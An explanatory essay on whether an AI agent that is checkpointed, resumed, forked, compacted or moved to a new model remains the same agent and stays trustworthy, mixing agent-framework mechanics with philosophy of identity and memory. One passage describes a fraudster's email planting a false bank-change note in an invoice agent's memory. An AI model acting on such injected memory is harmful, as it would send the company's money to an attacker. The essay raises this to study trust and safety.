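# Should a paused and resumed AI agent be trusted as the same agent?

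## What is saved when an AI agent is paused, and what comes back?

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop so that the model can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The harness builds the text that the model receives, runs the tools that the model calls and stores the results. Agents now work on tasks that take hours or days, and many of these tasks are interrupted, for example when a machine crashes or the agent has to wait for a person to answer a question. The harness saves some of the agent's state to storage, in what engineers call a checkpoint, and later restarts the agent from there.

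People often trust an agent because of something that happened before it was paused, such as a manager approving a payment or the agent passing a safety test. Whether they should still trust it after it resumes depends partly on which parts of the agent the checkpoint holds and where the rest comes from on restart.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. On a Friday afternoon, the agent opens an invoice for €18,400 from a packaging supplier, matches it to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account, prepares the payment and asks the finance manager to approve it. She has already left for the weekend, so the harness saves the agent's state and stops it. On Monday morning she clicks "approve", and the harness starts the agent again.

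### Every step is already a small restart

A language model retains nothing between calls. Its only input is its context, the text that the harness sends for that step. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that the interface developers use to reach its Claude models is stateless, so each request must include the full conversation so far. A developer can write some of Claude's earlier turns, and Claude will continue from them. Anthropic is testing one exception, in which its server stores the conversation and each request carries only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, so it would be lost during a longer pause.

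Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write the loop down compactly. Let I stand for the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which the harness places ahead of the conversation) together with the task. Let a₁ be the model's first response and o₁ what came back from the tool it called, and so on. The context before step t is then

hₜ = (I, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

and the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, turn hₜ into probabilities for the next response aₜ. Nothing in the formula measures time. Two seconds or two and a half days may separate one response from the next, and if the text is the same, the model receives the same input. A weekend pause is therefore the same kind of event as the gap between two ordinary steps. It just leaves far more time for the text, and everything else the agent depends on, to change.

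### The parts of a running agent

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent's state as five things: the user's goal, the conversation history, memory or retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment. To understand a pause, it helps to divide this state further by who keeps each part.

The model provider keeps the weights on its servers, where thousands of other customers use them too. The operator keeps the system prompt, which for the invoice agent might include an instruction never to pay into a new bank account without a phone call. The harness assembles the context from that prompt and the task history. Many agents also have a memory, meaning text or records outside the context that the harness reads back in later sessions (stretches of activity that the software treats as single units). The invoice agent's memory might include a note that this supplier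 tends to send duplicates.

The agent also has workspace files, such as the invoice and a spreadsheet of payments, and running processes, perhaps a browser open at the bank's website. It needs credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into other systems. It may have pending approvals, like the request now waiting for the finance manager. The bank, the supplier, the company's accounts and the manager herself are part of the outside world.

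The weights and the context together determine the probabilities of the next action. Every other part matters because it changes either the context or what an action does once the harness carries it out. A saved transcript can therefore look complete but omit most of what the payment depends on.

### Three kinds of checkpoint

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts twelve systems that checkpoint agents into three kinds by their recovery boundary, the line between the state a checkpoint restores and the state it leaves as it is.

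One kind of checkpoint saves the state of the framework, the software that tracks where the agent is in its work. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents out of connected components, saves one after each round of components finishes. According to Microsoft, the checkpoint contains the components' state, messages waiting for the next round, pending requests and responses, and shared data, so the invoice agent's open request for approval would come back. A component's private variables come back only if the developer has written code to save them. Without that code, a component's count of how much the agent has paid out today would restart from zero in a new run. The checkpoint does not include files or running programs. Whether a checkpoint survives also depends on where it is stored. LangChain, which makes the rival framework LangGraph, warns that its simplest storage option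 keeps checkpoints in working memory and loses them all when the process restarts.

Coding agents tend to checkpoint the files they work on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records the state of those files before each user prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic says the checkpoints cover edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, but miss changes made by shell commands, most edits by helper agents, and normally any edits a person makes by hand. If the invoice agent had updated the payment spreadsheet by running a script, restoring Friday's files would not undo the update.

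The broadest kind of save copies a whole machine. E2B rents out sandboxes, which are isolated cloud machines where agents can run programs. Its *Sandbox snapshots* describes a copy of both the files and the contents of memory, from which new sandboxes can start, but network connections drop. A cheaper variant, described in E2B's *filesystem only snapshots*, keeps the files and reboots the machine. The reboot ends every running process and can also bring in a newer version of E2B's software. Neither variant saves the bank's records, and neither usually contains the model, which runs on its provider's servers.

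Some systems belong to more than one of these kinds. One is Inspect, a program that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses for many of its tests of advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect saves the agent's own state (chiefly its messages), chosen folders in its sandbox, and the test's stored data and event history. It does not save the memory of running programs, unfinished tool calls, or anything the agent changed outside the sandbox. It makes checkpoints only between turns, by default after every 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). After a crash, it copies the saved folders into a fresh sandbox and continues. If a save fails, by default it logs a warning and keeps going. These limits are reasonable for a test, because repeating lost work mostly takes time and money, but a payment agent that loses its last 500,000 tokens may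 lose its only record of payments already made.

Wu and colleagues put the general situation into a formula. Write K for the set of components inside the recovery boundary and W for the outside world. A restoration at time r produces

(saved states of K) ⊕ (whatever states the other components have), with W as it stands at r

The saved states date from Friday. The other components may have changed since then or reset to an earlier starting state, and the outside world is as it is on Monday. The resumed agent works from a combination of states that may never have existed before, which can be unsafe even if the harness has restored every saved byte correctly.

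### Ways of starting again

To *resume* an agent is to continue from its latest saved state. What is restored varies even within one product. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, Claude Code restores the conversation, the model, any active goal and, depending on how the user resumes, the permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. The user has to supply several of the original launch options again, including extra settings files and the configuration of external tool servers. Claude Code does not rerun a tool that was still running when the process ended.

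*Rollback* means going back to an earlier checkpoint and continuing from there. Any records the system restores will no longer include the steps taken since that checkpoint, but those steps' effects on the outside world remain. Wu and colleagues point out that LangGraph then runs the later steps again, including calls to the model and to tools. This is harmless if a step looked up an exchange rate, but if it sent money, the money may be sent twice.

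A *fork* starts two or more continuations from one checkpoint. In E2B, pausing and resuming gives back a single sandbox, while one snapshot can start many. LangChain lets users fork from any checkpoint to explore alternatives. Two invoice agents forked from Friday's checkpoint would have the same transcript, including the same request for approval. If Claude Code users resume one session in two terminals without forking it, the messages from both are interleaved in one transcript.

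*Compaction* replaces a long context with a short summary, from which the agent continues. It often happens in the middle of work, without any pause, because a model can take in only so much text. In the scheme that Jiang and colleagues use, the harness waits until the context passes a set length and then asks the model for a handoff note on progress, key observations and possible next steps. With m for that note, the new context is

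h′ₜ = (I, m, the last k steps)

The system prompt survives word for word. Once an instruction that the finance manager typed halfway through the job is older than the last k steps, it survives only if the summary mentions it. Later compactions summarise the earlier summary along with whatever followed it.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much a model's probabilities change when it works from a summary instead of the full history, and trained Qwen3.5-4B to keep that change small. Its success rate was 4.3 percentage points higher on software tasks and 4.6 points higher on research tasks than that of a version trained on task success alone. The gains are modest and come from one small model, but they fit the suspicion that ordinary summaries leave out information the agent would have used.

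*Migration* moves the saved state to another machine. Claude Code needs the session file on the machine where it resumes, so Anthropic tells developers who work across machines to mirror their transcripts to shared storage. The operator can also *replace the model*, in which case the harness sends Friday's transcript to different weights. Models accept earlier turns regardless of who wrote them, so the new model continues from responses it did not produce. These changes can all happen at once, so Monday's invoice agent might start from a summary, on a new server, with a model released on Saturday.

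### Why the same checkpoint can lead to different actions

Even if the harness restores Friday's text exactly and sends it to the same model, the agent may act differently than it would have on Friday.

At each point in a response, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. Hydari and Iqbal note that the draw is repeatable in principle, because the same weights, context, sampling method, random-number generator state and numerical details of the computation must produce the same response. An agent's checkpoint typically holds only the context and perhaps the model's name.

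Operators can remove the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token. Responses still vary, because the scores shift slightly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds. How busy the service is can therefore alter the last digits of a score and, if two tokens are nearly tied, change which one the software picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still starts from the fact that a prompt can produce one response when processed alone and another in a batch.

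A long pause can probably also change an agent's output, though not necessarily for the worse. An agent resends its whole transcript at every step, so servers save time by keeping the intermediate results for the part they have already processed. After a weekend those results will usually be gone, and the server has to recompute them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compares reuse with recomputation on eighty multi-step tool-use tasks, at temperature zero and with one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. Between reuse and recomputation, the output of the model Qwen2.5-7B differed in 37.4 percent of tasks at 16-bit precision and in 82.5 percent with the weights compressed to four bits. Those figures count any difference in output, however trivial. In a separate test on school mathematics, switching between the two methods made some wrong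 answers right and some right answers wrong, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

Small differences grow because the harness turns tokens into actions. For the invoice agent, calling the payment tool and asking a colleague to check the bank account might be almost equally likely, and each choice puts different text into the context for the next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks. Runs with identical set-ups often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5 percent on all five attempts. These runs started at the beginning of a task, not from a checkpoint, and none involved compaction. The mechanism is the same from any starting text, though, so one successful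 run before a pause is weak evidence that the next run after it will succeed.

### From Friday to Monday

Over the weekend any part of the invoice agent may have changed.

| Part | What may be different on Monday |
|---|---|
| Weights | The provider has retired the old model and the harness calls a newer one |
| System prompt | The operator has lowered the largest sum the agent may pay |
| Context | A summary has replaced the transcript, and its latest date is still Friday's |
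| Memory | Another session has rewritten the note about this supplier |
| Workspace files | A colleague has corrected the payment spreadsheet by hand |
| Running processes | The browser at the bank's website has closed |
| Credentials | The bank login has expired, or an administrator has withdrawn it |
| Pending approvals | The manager has said yes, or a deputy has already said no |
| Outside world | The supplier has changed banks, or somebody has paid the invoice by phone |

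Whether a resumed agent is the same agent, whether it will behave the same way, and whether it still has its earlier permissions are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. In Claude Code, for example, two copies of a conversation can have different permissions even though nothing in their transcripts suggests they would behave differently. A copy made with the branch command stays in the same running process and keeps any permissions the user granted "for this session". A copy forked into a separate process has the same history, but the user has to grant those permissions again.

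The invoice agent could also come back completely unchanged and still do the wrong thing. If the supplier withdrew the invoice on Sunday, an agent that did exactly what it would have done on Friday would pay a bill the company no longer owes.

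## What would make the resumed agent the same agent?

The word "same" can mean exactly alike, which philosophers call *qualitative identity*, or one and the same thing, which they call *numerical identity*. Two new coins from one mint may be exactly alike, but they are two coins. A coin lost on Friday and found on Monday is one coin, even if it got scratched in between. If the harness starts two copies of the invoice agent from Friday's checkpoint, they are exactly alike at first, but there are two of them. If it starts one copy from a summary, Monday's agent is no longer exactly like Friday's, but it may still be numerically the same agent.

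Whether the resumed agent is the same agent depends on what an agent is and what it needs to continue existing. Philosophers have asked this about people for more than three centuries, and several of their answers also apply to AI agents.

### Memory, bodies and minds

*Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of John Locke's seventeenth-century *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, starts from the rule that one thing cannot have two beginnings and two things of the same kind cannot share one. Locke argues that what a thing needs to remain the same depends on its kind. A lump of matter becomes a different lump when it loses an atom, but an oak remains the same oak as it grows and loses branches, because its changing parts belong to one continuing life. He also notes that the force that moves a machine, such as a watch, comes from outside and is often absent while the machine is in good order.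 A stopped watch is still the same watch, which suggests that a pause alone need not end an agent either. However, a watch's parts stay together in one case, while a paused agent's parts are spread between the model provider, the operator and a storage service.

Locke argues that memory makes someone the same person over time. He defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times, and says a person extends as far back as their consciousness of past actions. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with all the prince's memories, the result would be the same person as the prince and would answer only for the prince's acts, though the neighbours would see the cobbler. Locke calls "person" a "forensic term", meaning that we use it to assign actions to whoever should be rewarded or punished for them. If Socrates awake knew nothing of what he had thought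 while asleep, punishing him for those thoughts would be like punishing a man for his twin's deeds.

Locke recognized that a mind might seem to remember doing something that someone else did. He could not rule this out and relied on the goodness of God to prevent it. It can happen to an AI agent, because a developer can write some of the agent's earlier turns. So a theory that bases identity on memory must also require that the memory came about in the right way.

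Later philosophers mostly divide over whether the body or the mind has to continue. Derek Parfit describes both views in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. On the physical criterion, a person lasts as long as enough of their brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person. On the psychological criterion, a person lasts as long as their mind (memories, intentions, character) continues through the right kind of cause, which in some versions can be any reliable cause.

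The physical and broad psychological criteria of identity lead to different conclusions in Parfit's teletransporter case. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars then builds an exact copy out of new matter. The traveller has died by the physical criterion but is alive on Mars by the broad psychological one. In a second version, the scanner leaves the original alive, and he talks to his replica over an intercom. The replica is exactly like him but is clearly someone else, because when one pinches himself the other feels nothing.

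Moving a checkpoint to another server is much like using the teletransporter, because only a description travels and new hardware rebuilds the agent from it. The original can also easily keep running.

### When one agent becomes two

Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) uses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins to argue that identity is not what people should care about. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit asks what happened to the original man.

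If both halves of a man's brain are successfully transplanted, there are three possible answers to whether he survives, and each has a problem. The first is that he does not survive. But people have survived the destruction of half their brain, so he would presumably have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The second is that he survives as just one of the two resulting people, but the halves are exactly similar, so nothing could make him one rather than the other. The third is that he is both, but the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so they are different people. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that the third answer also conflicts with the transitivity of identity, because if the original man is identical to both A and B, then A must be identical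 to B.

Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each successor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and that it fails to count as identity only because there are two successors. Identity is one-to-one and all-or-nothing, whereas the relations that matter can hold between one person and two successors, and most of them come in degrees. People rarely notice the difference because they do not divide. Parfit also observes that nobody expects every question of the form "Is it the same machine?" to have an answer.

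The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that psychological continuity cannot be the criterion of identity, because identity is logically one-to-one, while one person could be psychologically continuous with several later people. Some defenders replied that psychological continuity only needs to be one-to-one in practice. That reply doesn't work for AI agents, because their software ordinarily allows one agent to be forked into several.

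Suppose the harness forks Friday's invoice agent into A and B. If it had started only A, most people would call A Friday's agent. Starting B on another server changes nothing inside A, so A is equally reliable with or without B, and a safety test that Friday's agent passed is equally good evidence about both copies. But the copies cannot safely share permission to do something once. The finance manager approved one payment of €18,400, and if both copies act on her approval, the supplier receives €36,800.

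### Candidates for what an agent is

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes what users talk to as a quasi-agent, which has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the five conditions he uses to identify it. It must actually process the inputs and produce the outputs; it must last through the conversation; its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires must be coherent; they must match the ones it appears to have; and it must be a single unified system.

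The *weights* meet these conditions poorly. Chalmers argues that a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Locke imagined two separate consciousnesses sharing one body, one by day and one by night, and counted them as two persons. Similarly, one set of weights serves thousands of conversations at once, and the text of each is unavailable in the others. In his Selfridge Lecture, Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and home.

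The *running process*, a particular piece of hardware running the model, also fails, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may handle several conversations at once. Chalmers therefore considers the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computation happens. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is implemented on many machines around the world but is still one real cart that a customer can rely on.

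Many services switch models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers favors the *thread*, a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. On this view, the invoice agent survives its operator replacing the model over the weekend, as long as the new model continues from Friday's transcript.

Beckmann and Butlin think he should have stopped at the virtual instance. Their argument depends on the intermediate results that a model computes for each token and uses when producing later ones. These results can carry something like an intention. In one case, researchers found that Claude had represented the last word of a rhyming couplet, "rabbit", before writing any of the second line. Another model that took over partway through the line would receive only the words so far and might well end the line differently, so Beckmann and Butlin count a change of model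 as a new mind. If the same model moves to a new server, it recomputes nearly the same internal states from the transcript. They allow two descriptions of this case: either a new instance reconstructs its predecessor's history, or a single instance's states were interrupted and rebuilt.

This is a good argument that a transcript leaves out things that affect behaviour. It is less decisive about identity, because Beckmann and Butlin admit that a person might survive a comparable change through brain surgery. The recomputation tests described earlier also showed that rebuilding nearly the same states does not guarantee the same output.

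The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He argues that a transcript and similar weights connect one step to the next too weakly for anything to persist, and he calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the conversational character against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the *persona*, a stable character with its own values and traits that can be recognised when it returns. They consider tying the mind to a persona within one conversation, or to one that a single model produces across many conversations.

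The mechanics are the useful part of Chalmers's account for someone deciding whether to let an agent pay a bill, although Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for dealing mostly with mechanics and leaving out experience.

*Goals* are the candidate that lawyers tend to need. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want to pick out lasting units with coherent goals, because those are the units that penalties can influence. They also point out that a whole cluster of copies may share one set of goals, and that its members may equally well have competing ones. Goals therefore group agents together without always telling them apart. (A model can also be trained to regard any of several things as itself: *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses weights, instance, model family, goal and preference.)

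Other writers define identity by behaviour instead. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, asks whether a system remains "the same interlocutor" and requires five things together: memory, persistent goals, self-correction, stable style and opinions, and a stable role. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, describes an agent before and after compaction as two different entities, and offers a formula. Let B(A, t) be the probabilities with which agent A gives each possible response to an input at time t. The agent has identity continuity between t and t′ if

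D(B(A, t) ‖ B(A, t′)) < ε

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and ε is a threshold that someone has to choose.

This measures similarity, which is not transitive. Suppose the invoice agent phones the supplier before paying into a new bank account in 99 percent of cases on Friday, 95 percent after one compaction and 88 percent after a second. The divergence is about 0.025 for the first change and 0.029 for the second, but 0.092 between the first version and the last. With ε at 0.03, each version has identity continuity with the next, but the first does not have it with the last. Two forks would also pass the test, even though they are two agents. The measure is still useful, because a finance manager should want to know about a drop from 99 to 88 percent, but it doesn't establish which agent she has.

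### The engineering answer

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose a definition, RIPA for short, that leaves the model out of the agent altogether. They write the lasting part of an agent as

Pₜ = (Iₜ, Mₜ, Bₜ)

The agent continues when an authorised party carries three things across to the new set-up with a traceable history: its identity record (I), which includes its name, relationships and values; its private memory and unfinished work (M); and its "body" (B), the versioned code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness, the machine and the chat accounts people use to reach the agent can all be replaced. In a plain migration, I and B must keep the same version, while M may grow but must descend from the earlier memory.

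The definition distinguishes four operations that people often confuse. A *restart* recreates a process in the same environment. A *migration* replaces the model, harness, machine or chat account, and the agent continues if the checks succeed. *Replication* starts the same checkpoint more than once at the same time. The copies share a history, but none can safely act as the only continuation without some arrangement between them. *Descent* creates an agent with its own identity, private state and governance. What engineers usually call a fork may be replication or descent, depending on what its owner does with the copies.

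In Zhao and Zhao's design, a migration begins by stopping new work and blocking the old copy. The software then saves a checkpoint, checks its contents and history, connects it to the new model and credentials, and loads the private state. After further checks, the new copy takes over the right to act and continues the unfinished task. Each transfer of control raises a counter, and cooperating software refuses work that carries an old number. The design thus deals with branching by having someone choose a successor and record the choice, whereas Parfit found nothing about either successor that could make it the original.

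In a test on a working system called Enoch, one agent moved from a laptop to a desktop computer and back, changed from an OpenAI model in the Codex harness to Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and then moved from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity record, memory, body version and 22 past task numbers. In a separate supervised study, simple arithmetic tasks passed from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five control runs without a migration. When the experimenters killed one worker before it replied, the task resumed from its checkpoint, and the software rejected a reply carrying the old request's code.

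That is decent evidence that the bookkeeping works, though the tasks were easy. None of the tests involved a crash during an action in the outside world, such as a payment. Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the agent behaves the same way after its model changes, and their scheme does not cover a malicious copy with its own working credentials. For example, a second invoice agent with a valid bank password could ignore the counter, and the bank would have to stop it.

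### Where the verdicts conflict

If each operation happens on its own, and a plain resume uses the same model and the full transcript, whether the later agent is the same as the earlier one depends heavily on the criterion for sameness.

| Criterion | Resume | Fork | Compaction | Model upgrade | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Both copies are one agent | Same | Different | Same |
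| Running process | Probably different | At least one is different | Unaffected | Different | Unaffected |
| Virtual instance | Same, or a close successor | Two instances | Unclear | Different | Unclear |
| Thread | Same | Two threads with one past | Same, if a summary can continue a thread | Same | Same |
| Persona | Same, if the character returns | One character in two places | Same, if the character survives | Needs testing | Different, if the role changes |
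| Goals | Same | Shared until they diverge | Same, if the summary keeps them | Needs testing | Different, if the prompt sets new ones |
| RIPA | Same, if I, M and B return | Only an authorised copy continues | Same, if the lasting records continue | Same, after checks | Same history, new version of B |

A model upgrade ends the agent if the agent is its weights or a virtual instance, but not if it is a thread or an authorised combination of identity, memory and body. A fork produces either one agent in two places or two agents, depending on which of these definitions is used. Under Locke's memory criterion, the agent would survive a change of model, since he allows one consciousness to pass between substances, but after compaction it would no longer be answerable for anything the summary left out.

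More facts about the invoice agent would fill in some of the uncertain cells but wouldn't resolve these conflicts, because people could agree about which text, weights and permissions came back on Monday and still disagree about whether "the agent" did. It makes sense to choose the criterion based on what the answer will be used for. A laboratory's test of how a model responds to fraudulent invoices is evidence about those weights with that system prompt, so it no longer applies after an upgrade, even if the thread continues. The manager's approval is for a particular request, so it can still apply after an upgrade if the new model receives the request intact and has permission to carry it out.

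### Trust without identity, and identity without trust

Being the same agent does not make the resumed agent trustworthy. Suppose that on Thursday the invoice agent read an email from a fraudster and saved a false note saying that the packaging supplier had changed banks. On Monday it resumes with the same weights, thread and memory. By almost every criterion it is the same agent as on Friday, and it is about to send €18,400 to the fraudster. Even a perfect migration would preserve the false note. Zhao and Zhao accept that continuity "does not imply that every remembered goal or requested action is safe".

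We could keep the link between identity and trust by saying that a corrupted agent is no longer the same agent, but this would make trustworthiness part of the definition of identity. The manager would have to check the agent for corruption before she could know whether it was the same one, and by then she would learn nothing more by asking about its identity.

Trust does not require sameness either. Suppose the company deletes Friday's agent and sets up a new one with a different model and an empty memory. Staff test it on a few hundred past invoices, including fraudulent ones. It finds the manager's approval in the accounting system, and a clerk confirms the bank details by phone. This is a different agent by every criterion except possibly its goals and role, yet the company has better reason to let it pay than it had with Friday's agent. Similarly, when shifts change at a hospital, the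 new nurse can give the right drug because the chart, the prescription and her own training are in order.

Identity seems to matter for trust because, in people, the qualities we rely on usually come with it. A colleague who returns on Monday normally has the same skills, memories, character and employment contract she had on Friday, so recognising her face is enough. In an agent, each of these can change without the others, so recognising the agent is a poor substitute for checking the one that a particular decision depends on. This goes further than Parfit, who was writing about survival rather than trust, but he similarly argued that identity matters because of the other relations that normally accompany it.

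### Does responsibility need identity?

Defenders of identity can answer that trust involves more than prediction. A bookkeeper has a reason not to steal on Friday if she knows she could lose her job for it on Monday. The threat works because the person punished would be the person who stole. Locke built his account of persons around this idea, and Arbel and colleagues apply it to AI. They argue that a penalty that falls on the wrong agent will not deter the one that did the harm. An operator could also get rid of a bad record by restarting an agent under a new name, or attach an old agent's good record to a new one.

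This objection is serious, but much of it can be answered whether or not the agent is numerically the same. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. Thin identity requires a reliable record of who was running which copy, and such a record works as well for fifty forks as for one agent. Deterring the agent itself is harder, but a penalty influences an agent through its goals. If two forks both aim to get the company's invoices paid on time, suspending the company's payment account sets both back, whichever one broke the rule. Arbel and colleagues propose a human-owned legal entity run by AIs, which relies on the same mechanism because a penalty would take away assets that the AIs need for their goals.

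The objection is still partly right, because debts, bans and single-use permissions need a definite holder, and after a fork neither memory nor likeness can identify one. Human institutions face a version of this problem and rely on what they can prove. Locke noticed that courts punish a man for what he did while drunk even if he remembers none of it, because they can prove the deed and he cannot prove that he has forgotten it. Similarly, someone could record which copy of the invoice agent holds the approval before a second copy starts. If nobody does, and both copies pay the supplier, comparing their memories will not reveal which payment the manager approved, since both will remember asking her.

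## Should a resumed agent believe its own saved memory?

After a pause, an agent knows its past only through the text the harness gives it. Suppose the finance manager approves the €18,400 payment on Monday morning, but the server crashes before the agent sends the money, and the crash destroys the transcript. On Tuesday the harness starts the agent with a fresh context and loads its memory file, which contains the line "Manager approved packaging payment, Monday 9:10". The agent cannot remember writing this line, which would look the same if somebody else had written it.

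Asking whether the agent should "believe" the note means asking how far it should rely on the note when choosing what to do, so the question makes sense whether or not the agent has a mind. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory and its memory shapes its later decisions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

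### Deferring to an earlier or later self

The best-known principle about trusting oneself at another time looks forward. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 and called it Reflection. Let P₀(H) be the probability that someone gives to a claim H now, and P₁(H) the probability they will give it later. Reflection requires that

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n

If you learn that you will be 90 percent sure of something tomorrow, you should be 90 percent sure of it today. *Time-Slice Rationality* (Hedden 2015) gives the example of an unopened envelope of blood test results. If you somehow know that reading them will make you optimistic about your health, you should be optimistic already.

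The reflection principle fails when the later self is in a worse position to judge. Someone who plans to go out drinking may expect to believe, late that night, that they can drive home safely, but that is no reason to believe it now. Someone eating cereal knows that in ten years they will have forgotten today's breakfast, but they should still be sure now of what they are eating. Van Fraassen (1995) recounts that critics mostly used cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgement. A common repair makes an exception for times when you expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) similarly treats van Fraassen's version as a principle about favourable changes, such as learning, and adds a further principle to it.

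When Tuesday's agent looks back at what Monday's agent believed, its loss of evidence is a reason to defer to those beliefs. Hedden points out that if you believe that ten years ago you believed you were eating cereal, you should now believe that you were eating cereal then. Monday's agent received the manager's answer and Tuesday's agent did not, so on this point Tuesday's agent should accept whatever Monday's agent concluded.

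But Tuesday's agent has only a line of text that may or may not record Monday's conclusion. Hedden discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that shows how much this matters. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. A traveller who goes by the mountains keeps the memory of them, but if the traveller goes by the sea, the guardians replace that memory on arrival with a false memory of the mountains.

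Suppose you travel by the mountains, but would have arrived with a false memory of them if you had gone by the sea. On the way you can see the mountains, so you should be certain of your route. Once you arrive, you should be only 50 percent sure, because you would have the same memory either way. This is true even though your memory is accurate and nobody has altered it. In the same way, a genuine note from an honest agent can be nearly worthless as evidence if false notes are common enough.

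### The past self as a witness

Shangri La is awkward for the standard rule for changing one's beliefs, which philosophers call Conditionalization. When you learn E and nothing more, your new probability for H should be your old probability for H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

The traveller learns nothing about the route on arriving, so the rule never requires them to become less certain. The rule also cannot account for ordinary forgetting, because it assumes that evidence only accumulates.

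Hedden therefore rejects both Conditionalization and Reflection in favour of what he calls time-slice rationality. He holds that what you should believe at a time does not directly depend on what you believed at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past or future opinions should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's opinions. On this view, notes from your past self are evidence in the same way a colleague's notes would be.

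Hedden's main argument uses a version of the teletransporter in which one traveller enters in New York and two exact copies step out, in Los Angeles and San Francisco. He argues that we can know what the copies should believe about, say, quantum mechanics without settling whether either is the original traveller, because we only need to know what evidence each has. If he is right, the same is true of two forks of the invoice agent, or of a new model that takes over Friday's transcript.

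He replaces Reflection with the rule that you should adopt the opinion of any expert, meaning anyone who, as far as you know, is rational and has all your evidence plus more. Monday's agent comes close to being an expert on whether the manager clicked "approve", but it isn't one on whether to pay on Tuesday, because it knew nothing about what happened after the crash.

Treating notes as testimony also helps an agent weigh repeated claims. Hedden observes that if Alice and then Bob tell you the same thing, Bob's word adds less once you learn that he got it from Alice. An agent's summary, memory file and task list may all mention the approval because the software copied one entry into the others, in which case they count as one piece of testimony.

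A bias might make someone forget only the evidence against a view they like. Hedden holds that once the bias has gone, it can be rational for them to hold that view, because it fits the evidence they have left. He considers them unlucky. Compaction can put an agent in the same position if the summary keeps the manager's approval but drops her later doubts. The agent would then reason properly from what it has and still pay the wrong bill. To get correct payments, someone has to examine how the harness decides what to keep, as well as whether the agent reasons well after it resumes.

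### What plans need

The traditional argument for Conditionalization and Reflection is that people who violate them can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. In Hedden's example, you think E is 50 percent likely and H 75 percent likely given E, but if you learn E, you will give H only 65 percent. A bookmaker can offer you some bets today and another tomorrow, each of which looks fair to you at the time, and he adds a cent each time to tempt you. Whatever happens, you lose five dollars on the bets.

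Hedden replies that two people with different opinions can also harm their shared interests without either being irrational. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each prisoner does best by betraying the other, but both would prefer that neither did. Hedden thinks your selves today and tomorrow are in the same situation. This is a fair reply about rationality, but it doesn't help the company that owns the invoice agent, because the company pays for the mistakes of both sessions.

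*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a simpler failure of coordination. An agent chooses between a green button and a red one. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. An agent that works out the best response to each turn separately may still choose red if it expects to choose red on the other turn. An agent avoids this mistake by settling on one policy for both turns in advance.

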